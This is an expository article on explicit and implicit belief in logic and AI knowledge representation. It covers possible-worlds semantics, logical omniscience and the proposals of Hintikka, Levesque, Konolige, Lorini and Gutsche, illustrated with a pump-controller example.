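# Explicit and implicit belief as definitions of what an AI system knows

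## Belief and knowledge in a computer system: the basic notions

In logic and artificial intelligence, explicit belief and implicit belief are two relations that an agent can have to a sentence. An agent here is anything that holds information and acts on it, such as a person, a robot or a database program. Roughly, an agent explicitly believes the sentences it actually holds and implicitly believes whatever follows logically from them. The distinction matters for computers because a program stores a limited number of sentences and can work out some others quickly, but infinitely many more follow logically from the ones it stores. Researchers have proposed conflicting definitions of which of these sentences count as the program's beliefs and which count as its knowledge.

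A small example is enough to bring out the disagreement. A program that controls a pumping station stores these sentences:

- p: "pump 1 is running"
- q: "valve 3 is shut"
- "if p and q, then r", where r stands for "the tank pressure is rising"

The program has not derived r, nothing in its memory corresponds to r, and nobody has asked it about the pressure. An engineer might still say that the program believes and knows that the tank pressure is rising, since it has all the information it needs. The same engineer might deny this after watching the program leave the relief valve closed.

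### The knowledge base

A knowledge base, or belief base, is the set of sentences that a system stores and uses as premises. Not everything in a program's memory belongs to it. *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Brachman and Levesque, 2005) illustrates this with two short programs that answer questions about colours. The first has a separate print instruction for each item, printing "It's white" for "snow" and "It's green" for "grass". The second stores facts (snow is white, vegetation is green, grass consists of vegetation) and a rule that a thing has the colour of whatever it consists of, and uses a general procedure to look up the answer. Both programs print the same answers about snow and grass, but only the second has a knowledge base, because it keeps its facts in a separate store.

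Brachman and Levesque take the test from a hypothesis by Brian Smith. The stored structures must be ones that an outside observer would naturally read as statements, and they must help cause the behaviour that those statements would explain. The pump sentences pass if the control program consults them when it acts, so that deleting q would change what the program does.

Both colour programs also print that the sky is yellow. A system can use a false sentence in its knowledge base the same way it uses a true one, so AI researchers usually call the contents beliefs, even though the store is called a knowledge base. Hector Levesque gave this reason for the word when he published his logic of implicit and explicit belief in 1984. *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* likewise treats the propositions that the stored sentences express as the agent's beliefs.

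Researchers use the two words more loosely than this suggests. Brachman and Levesque say that a belief need not be true or held for appropriate reasons, and then stop distinguishing belief from knowledge, because they care only that the agent takes the world to be one way and not another. According to *Acting with Reasoning*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's AI textbook, people in the field tend to use "knowledge" for general information that a system keeps for a long time and "belief" for short-lived information that it revises. By that usage, the pump rule would be knowledge and the valve reading would be a belief, even if the rule were wrong and the reading were right.

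Philosophers have usually defined knowledge as a true belief that the believer has good grounds for holding. Edmund Gettier argued in 1963 that a belief can meet these conditions without being knowledge.

An account of what a system believes must cover more than the sentences it stores, because a program that acted only on those sentences would often act badly. Brachman and Levesque imagine a medical system with the information that a patient is allergic to one drug and that anybody allergic to that drug is also allergic to a second. No stored sentence links the patient to the second drug, yet the system should not prescribe it. They conclude that an action should depend on whether a condition holds in the world as the system believes it to be, not on whether a sentence stating the condition is in memory. Similarly, if the relief valve ought to open when the pressure is rising, then r matters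 even if it is not stored.

Besides the store itself, we therefore need a notion of how the world is according to the store. *The Logic of Knowledge Bases* (Levesque and Lakemeyer, 2022) is about the connection between the two. Motta (2002), in a review of the first edition also titled *The Logic of Knowledge Bases*, describes the book's approach as treating the knowledge base itself as an agent and asking what knowledge one can attribute to it.

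### Belief as truth in every compatible world

The standard way to make that companion notion precise came from philosophy. Georg Henrik von Wright began the formal study of epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, in 1951, and Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) gave the subject the possible-worlds interpretation that most later work builds on. A possible world is a complete and consistent way things could be, in which every sentence is either true or false. An agent's information rules out some of these worlds, and the agent believes φ if φ is true in all the worlds that remain.

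The pumping station example has three basic sentences, each of which can be true or false, so there are eight worlds. The information here is the knowledge base, so a world is compatible with it only if every stored sentence is true in that world.

| p | q | r | Stored sentence that rules the world out |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | none |
| true | true | false | "if p and q, then r" |
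| true | false | true | q |
| true | false | false | q |
| false | true | true | p |
| false | true | false | p |
| false | false | true | p, and also q |
| false | false | false | p, and also q |

Only one world remains, and r is true in it, so the controller believes r. If the engineers had not yet entered the rule, the world in the second row would also have remained, and the controller would have believed neither r nor its denial. The calculation does not involve anything the program has computed. Someone outside the system draws up the table, and the program need not contain a procedure for doing so.

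Let R(w) be the set of worlds compatible with the agent's information when w is the actual world. The agent believes φ at w if and only if φ is true at every world in R(w).

Knowledge is defined in the same way as belief, with the further condition that w itself always belongs to R(w). Suppose that the sensor on valve 3 has stuck and the valve is really open. The controller still believes q, but q is false in the actual world. The controller cannot know q, because knowledge would require q to be true in every world in a set that includes the actual one. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995), in *Reasoning About Knowledge*, call the resulting principle, that whatever an agent knows is true, the Knowledge Axiom, and report that philosophers have taken it to be the main property separating knowledge from belief. The definition does not require justification, the other traditional condition for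 knowledge.

Fagin and colleagues acknowledge that this is far from the everyday idea of a knower. They call it an external notion, one that a system's designer ascribes to the parts of the system, and they find it useful to ascribe knowledge even to wires. Their main illustration is a puzzle about children with muddy foreheads. Each child can see the others' foreheads but not their own. The father announces that at least one forehead is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether any child can tell if their own is muddy. If exactly two are muddy, every child answers no the first time. Each muddy child can then reason that if their own forehead were clean, the other muddy child would have seen no mud and answered yes, so both answer yes the second time.

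But a child who is slow at such reasoning might still say no. That child's information now excludes every world in which their forehead is clean, so the child knows it is dirty by the possible-worlds definition. Fagin and colleagues accept that this is not enough to answer the father, and that the child must also, in some sense, be able to compute the consequence. They do not think there is a single right model of knowledge, and they defend this one for particular uses, such as analysing what information computers in a network get from messages.

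### Logical omniscience

The definition attributes r to the controller, which seems harmless and may even be what the engineer wants, but it also attributes much more. Logicians call this logical omniscience, and it comes in three steps.

*Every logical truth is a belief.* A logical truth is true in all possible worlds, so it is true in all the worlds compatible with any agent's information, however little the agent has. The controller believes "r or not r", and it also believes logical truths too long to fit in its memory.

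*Every equivalent of a belief is a belief.* Two logically equivalent sentences are true in exactly the same worlds, so if one is true throughout R(w), the other is too. The stored rule "if p and q, then r" is equivalent to "if p and not r, then not q". The controller thus believes that if the pump is running and the pressure is not rising, valve 3 is not shut. This belief would be useful for finding a faulty valve, but a program that only applies its rules forwards, from conditions to conclusion, would never derive it. The same reasoning shows that an agent believes every logical consequence of a belief. If φ entails ψ, then φ is equivalent to "φ and ψ", so an agent that believes φ also believes "φ and ψ", and therefore ψ.

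*An inconsistent believer believes everything.* Suppose that two sensors disagree about valve 3 and the controller stores both q and "not q". No possible world makes both true, so R(w), the set of worlds compatible with the controller's information, is empty. The controller believes a sentence unless it is false in some world in R(w). Since there is no such world, the controller believes every sentence, including that the pressure is rising and that it is not rising. Knowledge doesn't have this problem, because R(w) then always contains at least the actual world. For belief, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) explains that logicians commonly require at least one world to be compatible with the agent's information. This avoids the absurd result by excluding inconsistent believers, so the theory no longer covers a controller that stores contradictory readings.

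Other adjustments to R, such as adding or dropping the requirement that agents believe that they believe whatever they believe, do not help with the first two steps. Fagin and colleagues point out that agents still know all logical truths and all consequences of what they know, whatever conditions one places on R. Those two properties come from the possible worlds themselves, each of which is complete and obeys the laws of logic.

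### Hintikka's replies

Hintikka saw the problem of logical omniscience in 1962, before it had that name. He wrote that we cannot infer that a person knows q merely because q follows from something they know, since they may not see the connection. He kept the rules that license this inference but reinterpreted them. According to *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* (Jago, 2006), he took the logic to describe which denials of knowledge are defensible. If someone knows p, and an acceptable argument could show them that q follows, it would be unreasonable for them to keep saying that they do not know whether q.

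Jago thinks that the reply fails, and his objection is hard to answer. If "defensible" depends on which arguments the agent would accept, it does not match the logic. Almost anyone would accept that nothing is both red all over and green all over, but under Hintikka's rules an agent does not automatically know this. The rules also imply that people know sentences too long for anyone to read, for which nobody could accept an argument. If "defensible" means only that no proof leads from what the agent knows to the sentence in question, it matches the logic perfectly but merely restates the rule it was supposed to justify. The mismatch is even clearer for a computer, because a controller that can only look up stored sentences accepts no arguments at all, so the reading based on acceptance gives no reason to credit it with r.

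"Impossible Possible Worlds Vindicated" (1975) revises Hintikka's earlier view. It lists four statements that cannot all be true: (1) an agent knows whatever is true in every world that is possible as far as it can tell; (2) agents sometimes fail to know consequences of what they know; (3) logical truths are those true in every logically possible world; and (4) every world that is possible as far as an agent can tell is logically possible. Hintikka rejects the fourth because people may have to consider options that look possible but contain a hidden contradiction.

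Hintikka pictured a world as an urn of objects to keep impossible worlds from being arbitrary. Checking a sentence with "every" or "some" means drawing objects from the urn, and each "every" or "some" nested inside another requires a further draw. The same objects are available at every draw in an ordinary world, whereas in an impossible world they change, but only after enough draws that a person who considers only sentences needing a few would not notice.

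The construction does not help in the pumping station example. The sentences p, q and r and the rule contain no "every" or "some", so checking them takes no draws, and r is true in each of Hintikka's urns where the stored sentences are true. The controller still believes r and everything else that a truth table could establish, however large the table. With 100 basic sentences instead of three, the table would have 2¹⁰⁰ rows, which is more than 10³⁰. Other logicians have allowed stranger worlds, and Levesque's 1984 logic replaces worlds with descriptions that can be incomplete or contradictory.

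### What is held, what follows, what can be worked out

Ordinary judgements do not settle whether an agent believes or knows the consequences of what it already believes or knows. The lecture notes *Epistemic Logic* observe that a person who knows the axioms of a mathematical theory does not automatically know all its theorems. Yet if Alice knows that Bob is in the living room, we readily say that she knows someone is in the living room, even if she has never had that thought. Eberle's *A Logic of Believing, Knowing, and Inferring* (1974) takes a stricter view, which it credits to the philosopher Keith Lehrer. On this view, a person who knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ is entitled to infer ψ, but does not know ψ before drawing the inference.

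The sentence r, which says that the pressure is rising, falls between these cases. It follows in one easy step from what the controller stores, but the controller has not taken that step. Whether the controller believes r depends on which definition of belief we choose. If its beliefs are only the sentences it stores, it does not believe r. If they are all the sentences that follow from those, it believes r, and also every theorem of logic. If they are the sentences it can work out, the answer depends on which inference procedure it runs and how long that procedure is allowed to run.

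## Implicit belief: everything that follows from what is held

An agent implicitly believes φ, written Lφ, if φ follows logically from the sentences the agent holds. For a program, those sentences are its knowledge base K, and its implicit beliefs are the deductive closure of K, written Cn(K). A sentence belongs to Cn(K) if it is true in every possible world in which all of K is true. For the pump controller, Cn(K) contains the three stored sentences (p, q and "if p and q, then r") and also r, "the tank pressure is rising", which the controller has never derived.

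The definition gives implicit belief these properties:

- Every sentence in K is in Cn(K), because a sentence follows from itself.
- Every tautology is in Cn(K), even if K is empty.
- If φ and "if φ, then ψ" are in Cn(K), so is ψ.

The closure can leave questions open. A controller that stores only "pump 1 or pump 2 is running" implicitly believes that at least one pump is running, but has no implicit belief about which. The closure also excludes reasonable guesses. Doyle (1989), in *Constructive Belief and Rational Representation*, points out that everyday reasoning relies on default conclusions, which do not follow logically from what a system stores. A controller that assumes a valve works unless it has a fault report does not implicitly believe that the valve works.

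### What closure describes

Closure fails as an account of what an agent has noticed, because it makes every agent logically omniscient. Levesque's 1984 paper kept the logic but reinterpreted it, so that Lφ means φ would be true if all the agent's beliefs were true, whether or not the agent has noticed this. "The controller implicitly believes r" then means only that if everything in the store is true, the pressure is rising. This can be true even if the controller reasons very poorly.

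Hintikka mentioned this option in 1962, in a passage that replaces "a knows that p" with "It follows from what a knows that p". Dantas quotes the passage in *Logical Omnipotence and Two notions of Implicit Belief*. Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2015) note in *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents* that Hintikka did not favour this reading. Levesque later adopted it and gave explicit belief its own logic.

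The new reading makes closure unsuitable as a standard of good reasoning. Suppose a rational agent believes all and only the consequences of its information. Dantas objects that if "believes" means implicit belief, every agent trivially believes all the consequences of its information, even an agent that stores nothing and never reasons. The objection is correct, but it only counts against using implicit belief to measure rationality, which Levesque's reading does not require.

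Logicians usually define Lφ as true when φ is true in every world compatible with what the agent believes. Levesque cautioned that more can be true in all those worlds than follows logically from the beliefs. Suppose the controller stores p and q but not the rule. Both sentences are true in two worlds, one where r is true and one where it is false. If a modeller treats only the first world as compatible with the controller's beliefs, then r is an implicit belief even though p and q do not entail it.

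One remedy is to calculate the worlds from the belief base. In Lorini's *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases* (2018), a state is possible for an agent if it makes every sentence in the agent's belief base true. Agents can still implicitly believe more than follows from their own belief bases, but this is deliberate, because the logic also has a common ground of things that all the agents take for granted. In Lorini's example, two agents each store a sentence a, and their common ground includes "if a, then b". Both implicitly believe b, though b does not follow from either agent's belief base alone. *Base-based Model Checking for Multi-Agent Only Believing (long version)* (2023) also computes an agent's possible states from its belief base.

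### Uses

Closure is a good way to describe the information in a database without describing how the database is built. *Foundations of a functional approach to knowledge representation* (1984), a companion to Levesque's paper on belief, characterises a knowledge base by what one can ask it or tell it about a domain, not by its data structures. A second controller that stores p, q and r as three separate facts has a different store from the pump controller, but exactly the same worlds make both stores true, so they have the same closure. An engineer who wants to know what information each controller has can treat them as equal.

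They stop being equal when the engineer finds that valve 3 is open and deletes q. The first controller then has only p and the rule, which together don't imply r. The second still stores r. Closure therefore describes a store's information at one moment, but to predict how a correction will change it, we need to know which sentences are stored.

Closure also includes things a speaker could remind someone of without telling them anything new. In *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz describes explaining to a ten-year-old why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. A two-digit number with digits a and b equals 10a + b, which is 9a + (a + b). Since 9a is always divisible by 3, the number and its digit sum leave the same remainder when divided by 3. According to Schwarz, the child already knew each of these facts, and the explanation only made explicit what she knew.

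Finally, closure sets an upper limit on what can be deduced. If a secret does not follow from what an eavesdropper has, no valid reasoning will extract it. But an eavesdropper may be unable to deduce a secret that does follow, and Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, give security as a field where this matters. The prime factors of a large number follow from the number itself, so anyone who has the number implicitly knows its factors. Yet a security analyst may need to model an adversary who cannot compute them.

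### The axioms of arithmetic

Peano's axioms are a short list of principles about the natural numbers, such as that every number has a successor. Anyone who accepts these axioms also implicitly believes every theorem that follows from them, including theorems whose shortest proofs are too long to read. Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience*, calls it absurd to say that this person knows all the theorems, and traces the problem back to Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates asks a slave boy how long the side of a square must be if its area is to be twice that of a square with side two. The boy wrongly guesses four, then three. Socrates leads him to the right answer, the diagonal of the original square, and argues that the boy had the notion in him from the start. Parikh sees a tension here, because deduction seems unnecessary if the boy already had the belief, yet Socrates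 needed it to change the boy's mind.

On Levesque's reading, a person who accepts the axioms of arithmetic implicitly believes every theorem, simply because the theorems are true if the axioms are. But we can't build a program that reliably reports these implicit beliefs. A program can list the theorems one by one and will eventually reach any given one, but no program can decide for every sentence of arithmetic whether it is a theorem. This has been proved for all algorithms, so giving the program more time does not help.

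In arithmetic, too, defining implicit belief by possible worlds can give very different results from defining it by consequences. Parikh's example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which was still open when he wrote. If the conjecture is false, some even number is a counterexample, and a finite calculation from Peano's axioms proves that it is one. Anyone who accepts the axioms then implicitly believes that the conjecture is false. If the conjecture is true, it is necessarily true and so holds in every possible world. Under the worlds definition, everyone then implicitly believes it, even people who have never accepted an axiom. Under the consequences definition, only people whose beliefs entail it do, and accepting Peano's axioms is enough only if those axioms prove it.

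### One contradiction

A controller that stores both q and "not q" believes everything by the possible-worlds definition, and its closure also contains every sentence. For any sentence s, such as "the tank is full of milk", q entails "q or s", which together with "not q" entails s.

Levesque's reading doesn't help here, because the controller's beliefs can't all be true, so we can't describe how the world would be if they were. The problem also affects databases, the use for which closure seemed best suited. A database with a million accurate records and one contradictory pair has the same closure as a database that holds only the pair. People don't infer everything from a contradiction. Parikh imagines someone who accepts that all men are equal and that Gandhi and Hitler were both men, but denies that the two were equal. This person is still unlikely to agree that pigs fly.

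Lorini's logic handles the problem by requiring consistent belief bases, but real stores are not always consistent. Doyle mentions another response, which is to take only the consequences of a consistent part of the store. The controller's store has two largest consistent parts. Both contain p and the rule, but one also contains q, so r follows from it, while the other contains "not q", and r does not follow. Logic gives no reason to prefer either part. Doyle proposes that the system choose the set of conclusions it expects to serve it best, so a controller might work from the set with r if opening the relief valve unnecessarily would do much less harm than a burst tank. This is sensible engineering, but it makes the result depend on the system's preferences as well as on what it stores.

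Other approaches keep the conflicting beliefs apart. One of Fagin and Halpern's logics in *Belief, awareness, and limited reasoning* gives an agent several frames of mind. The agent can believe q in one frame and "not q" in another without believing "q and not q" in any. Implicit belief pools the frames, however, so the contradiction can reappear in what the agent implicitly believes. Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, similarly advises that a person who finds a contradiction and has no time to repair it should sometimes live with it and try to keep it isolated.

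### Stalnaker's question

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who wrote two papers on logical omniscience in the 1990s, pressed the question of how a notion closed under consequence is related to belief at all. The difficulty comes from three premises:

1. An agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds compatible with its information.
2. If some sentences are true in all those worlds, so are their logical consequences.
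3. Real agents do not believe all the consequences of what they believe.

The first two premises together contradict the third. If we keep to possible worlds, we cannot dispute premise 2, so we must either restrict premise 1 to ideal agents, say that premises 1 and 3 concern different kinds of belief, or deny premise 3.

Restricting premise 1 makes implicit belief an idealisation, like a frictionless surface in physics. Many logicians still treat it as one. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) describes solving logical omniscience as finding the right balance between idealisation and the modelled agents' logical abilities. But a good idealisation leaves out something that matters little for the purpose at hand. Stalnaker objected in 1991, in a passage that Klassen and colleagues quote, that an agent who already has every consequence of its beliefs would have no reason to compute anything.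 A logic that leaves out computation therefore leaves out something essential to being rational.

The ideal would often be a bad standard for real agents to approach. Harman argues that it would be irrational to fill a finite memory with as many consequences as possible, and that when beliefs imply something absurd, one should often give up a belief instead of accepting the conclusion. Dantas adds that methods suited to an unlimited reasoner can be useless to a limited one. For example, if checking took no time, guessing at random and checking each guess would solve any problem whose answers can be checked.

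Levesque holds that premises 1 and 3 do not conflict, because premise 1 defines implicit belief and premise 3 is about explicit belief. But ordinary belief seems to match neither concept. Kaplan and Schubert (2000), in *A computational model of belief*, observe that people who can answer "Is twelve a prime number?" will usually say they knew the answer all along, even if they had never considered it. Asked about 97, most have to work it out, and they say that they know it now. Closure includes both answers. According to Kaplan and Schubert, many logics of explicit belief err in the other direction and cannot predict that someone who believes that Fido is a terrier and that terriers are dogs also believes that Fido is a dog. Harman uses "implicit belief" for something close to the ordinary notion, covering only what one's explicit beliefs obviously imply, such as that 10,001 + 1 = 10,002.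 These differences do not make closure incoherent, but combining it with a logic of explicit belief may still leave ordinary belief without a theory.

The boldest response denies premise 3 and treats implicit belief as the basic notion. On this view, a belief state is a way of taking the world to be, and whether someone assents to a particular sentence also depends on words and on access to information. Schwarz gives the example of a man in a T-shirt who says he does not know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. He is sure that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, which is the same temperature, so the fact he lacks is about the Fahrenheit scale. Other failures do not involve words. A poor chess player who walks into checkmate in two moves knew where each piece could go but had not put the facts together, which Schwarz calls a problem of access, not ignorance.

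Stalnaker explains such cases by dividing beliefs into separate states, which an agent may fail to combine. Schwarz thinks this is still too crude, since the same chess player may combine two or three facts easily and fail with seven or eight. He argues that we need a model of how agents store and retrieve information, and he is not sure that a simple model exists. If he is right, implicit belief explains little of what the chess player does until we add an account of access.

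Parikh also starts from the idea that choices reveal beliefs, but reaches the opposite conclusion about closure. He imagines Carol, who gives event X a probability of 0.3, event Y 0.3, and "X or Y" 0.8. No assignment of probabilities to worlds yields these numbers, because "X or Y" can have at most 0.6. Carol can still accept bets at these odds, and an opponent can combine them so that she loses money whatever happens. Her choices are unwise but possible, so a theory that infers beliefs from choices has to allow belief states that break the laws of logic and probability.

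## Explicit belief as stored sentences, and Levesque's alternative

On the simplest definition, a system explicitly believes exactly the sentences in its knowledge base. The pump controller therefore explicitly believes p, q and "if p and q, then r", but it does not explicitly believe r, "the tank pressure is rising", until it adds r to its knowledge base.

Logicians call this the syntactic approach, because what a system believes depends on the exact form of its sentences and not only on their meaning. Halpern and Pucella formalize it by giving each possible world a list of sentences. The agent knows φ at a world if φ is on that world's list. They prove that for every finite set of sentences there is a model in which the agent knows those sentences and no others. An agent can therefore believe "p and q" without believing p, and no form of logical omniscience remains.

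It disappears because the definition places no conditions on the list. Fagin and colleagues complain that we learn little about knowledge from such a model, because it represents what an agent knows without explaining it. The possible-worlds definition offers an explanation but attributes too much knowledge to the agent.

### What makes a store a belief base

Hadley, in *The Many Uses of 'Belief' in AI*, raises the worry that the definition is circular. A controller stores many sentences that it does not believe. These may include last week's readings, the text of its error messages and a training scenario in which valve 3 is open. If we identify the belief base as the part of memory that contains the beliefs, we have used belief to define belief.

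Hadley's repair identifies the belief base by how the agent uses it. A sentence belongs to the base if the agent is willing to use it as a premise in planning its actions, unless the agent has a motive to hide its beliefs. The agent need not be able to act on the sentence directly. The controller cannot do anything with "if p and q, then r" alone, but it can use the rule to derive r and then open the relief valve. As with Smith's condition, q passes the test because the controller relies on it, and the training scenario fails the test.

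Hadley points out that the repair requires an agent to interpret a sentence before it can act on it, at least well enough to draw consequences that bear on its experience. Most AI work on belief ignores this requirement because a system's users supply the meanings. Hadley thinks that a general theory of belief cannot rely on people to do this, but sets the problem aside and assumes that agents can interpret what they store.

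The repair also loosens the link between belief and storage. Suppose the controller derives r in temporary memory, uses it as a premise to decide to open the relief valve, and then discards it. If q is a belief because the controller uses it as a premise, then r seems to be a belief too, even though the controller did not keep it.

### "p or q" and "q or p"

Levesque objected in 1984 that defining beliefs as stored sentences treats too many beliefs as distinct. If another controller stores "pump 1 or pump 2 is running", then by the syntactic definition it does not believe "pump 2 or pump 1 is running" unless it stores that sentence too. Yet the two sentences seem to express one belief. Hadley reports a similar complaint about "Mary has a brother" and "Mary has a male sibling". Many philosophers hold that nobody can believe one without believing the other, even someone who has never heard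 the word "sibling".

Not everyone accepts the objection. Reichgelt (1989), in *Logics for reasoning about knowledge and belief*, discusses it for "and" instead of "or" and agrees with Fagin and Halpern that an agent who believes "A and B" need not believe "B and A". Order matters in the programming language Prolog, which checks the conditions of a rule from left to right, so a program may answer a question when the conditions come in one order and run forever when they come in the other. Names give another reason to distinguish beliefs by their wording. In Hadley's example, a child called Becky believes that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn* but does not believe that Sam Clemens did, though both names refer to the same man. A definition based on stored sentences can distinguish these beliefs.

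Reichgelt adds that anyone who still dislikes the result can adopt an axiom that makes the two orders interchangeable. But we then have to decide which other rewordings to allow, such as removing a double negation or replacing "p and p" with "p". According to Hadley, opponents of the syntactic approach disagree about this. Some insist that "p or q" and "q or p" are the same belief, while others hesitate to allow any logical transformation, however simple.

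Another reply is that some builders of AI systems never meant to analyse belief. Hadley's example is Andrew Haas, who used the syntactic approach in the mid-1980s because it made planning systems possible. A robot that can interpret its stored sentences can derive useful plans from them, even if another robot would word the same plans differently. This defence is fair, but Hadley notes that the robot will communicate poorly if it cannot conceive of another agent putting its plans in other words. For example, if a controller asks a neighbouring station about "pump 1 or pump 2" and the station has stored "pump 2 or pump 1", the controller should not conclude that the station has no information.

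### Konolige's deduction model

Kurt Konolige's deduction model of belief, from his 1984 Stanford thesis, adds inference rules to the stored sentences. As Reichgelt describes it, an agent believes every sentence that it can derive from a base set by applying its rules any number of times. The rules can be incomplete, so that the agent cannot derive some logical consequences of the base set.

What the pump controller believes now depends on its inference rules. Suppose it has only modus ponens, which derives ψ from φ and "if φ, then ψ". It cannot derive r from its stored sentence "if p and q, then r", because modus ponens needs the single sentence "p and q", and the controller stores p and q separately. If we add a rule that joins two sentences with "and", it believes "p and q" and therefore r. It still does not believe "if p and not r, then not q", although this is equivalent to "if p and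 q, then r", because neither inference rule can produce it.

Fagin and colleagues give similar examples. A student who has never learned to subtract the same quantity from both sides of an equation may know that x + a = b without concluding that x = b − a. A program may be able to infer that A = C from A = B and B = C, but not that f(4) = 24 from f(1) = 1 and f(x) = x · f(x − 1).

Missing rules can also stop an agent from deriving every sentence from a contradiction. A controller that stores both q and "not q", and has only modus ponens and the rule for "and", can derive "q and not q". It can never derive "the tank is full of milk", because the classical derivation needs a rule that introduces "or", and the controller has none. The rules also settle the dispute about word order. An agent believes both versions if it has a rule for swapping the two sides of "or". Without that rule, it may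 believe only the version it stores.

Reichgelt's main criticism is that the agent still believes everything its rules could ever produce. With the rule for "and", the controller believes p, "p and p", "p and p and p" and so on without end. If we object to logical omniscience because real agents have limited resources, we should object to this as well. Konolige sketched a remedy that labels each sentence with the number of rule applications needed to derive it, so that conclusions needing too many can be excluded. But Konolige joined the label to the sentence with "and", and Reichgelt pointed out that an agent that can split such sentences can remove the label and keep the conclusion. Reichgelt's correction expresses the label as a relation between the number and the name of the sentence, which the agent cannot split.

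### Belief bases and faulty reasoners

Konolige's model has a single notion of belief that covers both the belief base and whatever the agent derives from it. In Lorini's, an agent explicitly believes only what is in its belief base and implicitly believes whatever follows from the base and the common ground.

The bases can include sentences about what other agents explicitly believe. Suppose the common ground includes "if pump 1 is running, the power is on", controller 2 stores "pump 1 is running", and controller 1 stores "controller 2 explicitly believes that pump 1 is running". Controller 2 then implicitly believes that the power is on. Controller 1 implicitly believes that controller 2 has this implicit belief, because controller 2's base contains "pump 1 is running" in every state compatible with controller 1's base.

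Lorini's axioms make every explicit belief an implicit one, but no axiom connects one explicit belief with another. An agent can explicitly believe p and explicitly believe q without explicitly believing "p and q", and it can explicitly believe a sentence without explicitly believing any equivalent sentence. Lorini counts the latter as an advantage over earlier logics. Deciding whether a formula of the logic can be true is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it needs only memory polynomial in the formula's length but is as hard as any problem with that property. Ordinary logics of belief for several agents have the same complexity, so by this common measure the added detail does not make the logic harder to use.

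Gutsche's *A Closure-Based Semantics for Inconsistency Tolerant Agents*, written for a July 2026 workshop in Lisbon, changes the definition of implicit belief in Lorini's logic so that agents need not believe every consequence of their belief bases. Each agent has its own closure function, which takes a set of sentences and returns everything the agent can infer from them. The function may miss some consequences of those sentences and may also return conclusions that don't follow from them, whereas Konolige assumed that agents reason soundly. Gutsche shows that ordinary possible-worlds models correspond exactly to the special case in which every agent's reasoning is complete.

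One of Gutsche's motivating examples is a person who pays €10 a month for a subscription that halves all prices, spends €100 a year at the reduced prices, and believes that the subscription saves money. The subscription costs €120 a year and saves €100, so the person's beliefs are inconsistent, but the person has not done the calculation.

In a longer example, Alice believes that a restaurant is cheap, that no restaurant is both cheap and expensive, that Bob finds a restaurant cheap whenever she does, and that she finds a restaurant expensive whenever Bob finds it cheap. Together these beliefs imply that the restaurant is both cheap and expensive. Gutsche lets Alice organise her reasoning around two questions, how she classifies the restaurant and how Bob does, and combine beliefs only when they bear on the same question. She concludes that the restaurant is not expensive and that Bob finds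 it cheap. She does not notice the contradiction because she never combines Bob's opinion with her belief that she finds expensive whatever he finds cheap.

Gutsche requires that running a closure function on its own output adds nothing new, which excludes some limited reasoners. Suppose a controller stores a, "if a, then b" and "if b, then c", but has time to apply only one rule. It can infer b but not c. A second run, with b now in the store, would add c, so the controller's inferences do not form a closure function. Gutsche notes that one could generalise the approach to arbitrary functions, which would include this controller.

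### Levesque's situations

Levesque's 1984 logic uses neither the store nor the inference rules. He wanted explicit belief to be coarser than storage and finer than truth in all compatible worlds. He kept the idea that an agent believes what is true in every case it considers possible, but allowed cases that are not possible worlds.

He called these cases situations, a term he took from the work of Jon Barwise and John Perry on the meaning of natural language. Unlike a possible world, a situation can make a basic sentence true, false, neither or both. Truth and falsity therefore need separate rules:

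- "Not φ" is true in a situation if φ is false there, and false if φ is true there.
- "φ and ψ" is true if both parts are true, and false if at least one part is false.
- "φ or ψ" is true if at least one part is true, and false if both parts are false.
- "If φ, then ψ" is short for "not φ, or ψ".

Let S be the set of situations that the agent takes to be possible. The two kinds of belief are then:

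- Bφ, explicit belief, holds if φ is true in every situation in S.
- Lφ, implicit belief, holds if φ is true in every possible world compatible with some situation in S.

A world is compatible with a situation if every sentence that is true in the situation is true in the world, and every sentence that is false in the situation is false in the world. A situation in which some sentences are neither true nor false is compatible with several worlds, one for each way of assigning truth values to those sentences. A situation in which a sentence is both true and false is compatible with no world.

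Suppose that the pump controller takes just two situations to be possible:

| Situation | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | true | true | true |
| s₂ | both true and false | true | neither |

The sentences p and q are true in both situations. The stored rule, which is short for "not p, or not q, or r", is also true in both, in s₁ because r is true and in s₂ because "not p" is true. The controller therefore explicitly believes all three stored sentences. It does not explicitly believe r, because r is not true in s₂. But it implicitly believes r, because no possible world is compatible with s₂ and r is true in the only world compatible with s₁.

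Every explicit belief is also an implicit belief. If φ is true in a situation, φ stays true however the situation's gaps are filled, so φ is true in every compatible world.

### How omniscience fails

Levesque listed four sets of sentences that can each be true together in his logic, but could not be if explicit belief were truth in all the possible worlds compatible with the agent's information. For each set, a single situation in S, described in the second column, is enough to make the sentences true.

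| Set that can be true together | Situation | What the agent escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Bp, B(if p, then q), not Bq | p is both true and false, q is neither | believing what follows from its beliefs |
| not B(p or not p) | p is neither true nor false | believing every logical truth |
| Bp, not B(p and (q or not q)) | p is true, q is neither | believing every equivalent of a belief |
| Bp, B(not p), not Bq | p is both true and false, q is neither | believing everything after a contradiction |

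An agent can fail to believe a logical truth because a situation in S is incomplete, but it can fail to apply modus ponens only if some situation in S is contradictory. Suppose p and "if p, then q" are both true in a situation. The conditional is short for "not p, or q", so either q is true there or "not p" is, which contradicts p.

### What explicit belief still includes

Levesque proved that, in his logic, an agent who explicitly believes α must also explicitly believe β if and only if α entails β in relevance logic, a family of logics in which an argument's premises must have some bearing on its conclusion. He used Alan Anderson and Nuel Belnap's version. In terms of situations, α entails β if β is true in every situation in which α is true.

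The proof follows directly from that description of entailment. If α entails β and α is true in every situation in S, then so is β. If α does not entail β, there is a situation in which α is true and β is not, and an agent whose S contains only that situation believes α without believing β.

The theorem gives Levesque the result he wanted about word order, because "p or q" entails "q or p". Several other consequences are less obvious:

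- "p or q" entails "it is not the case that both not p and not q".
- "If p and q, then r" entails "if p and not r, then not q".
- p entails "p or s", whatever s is.
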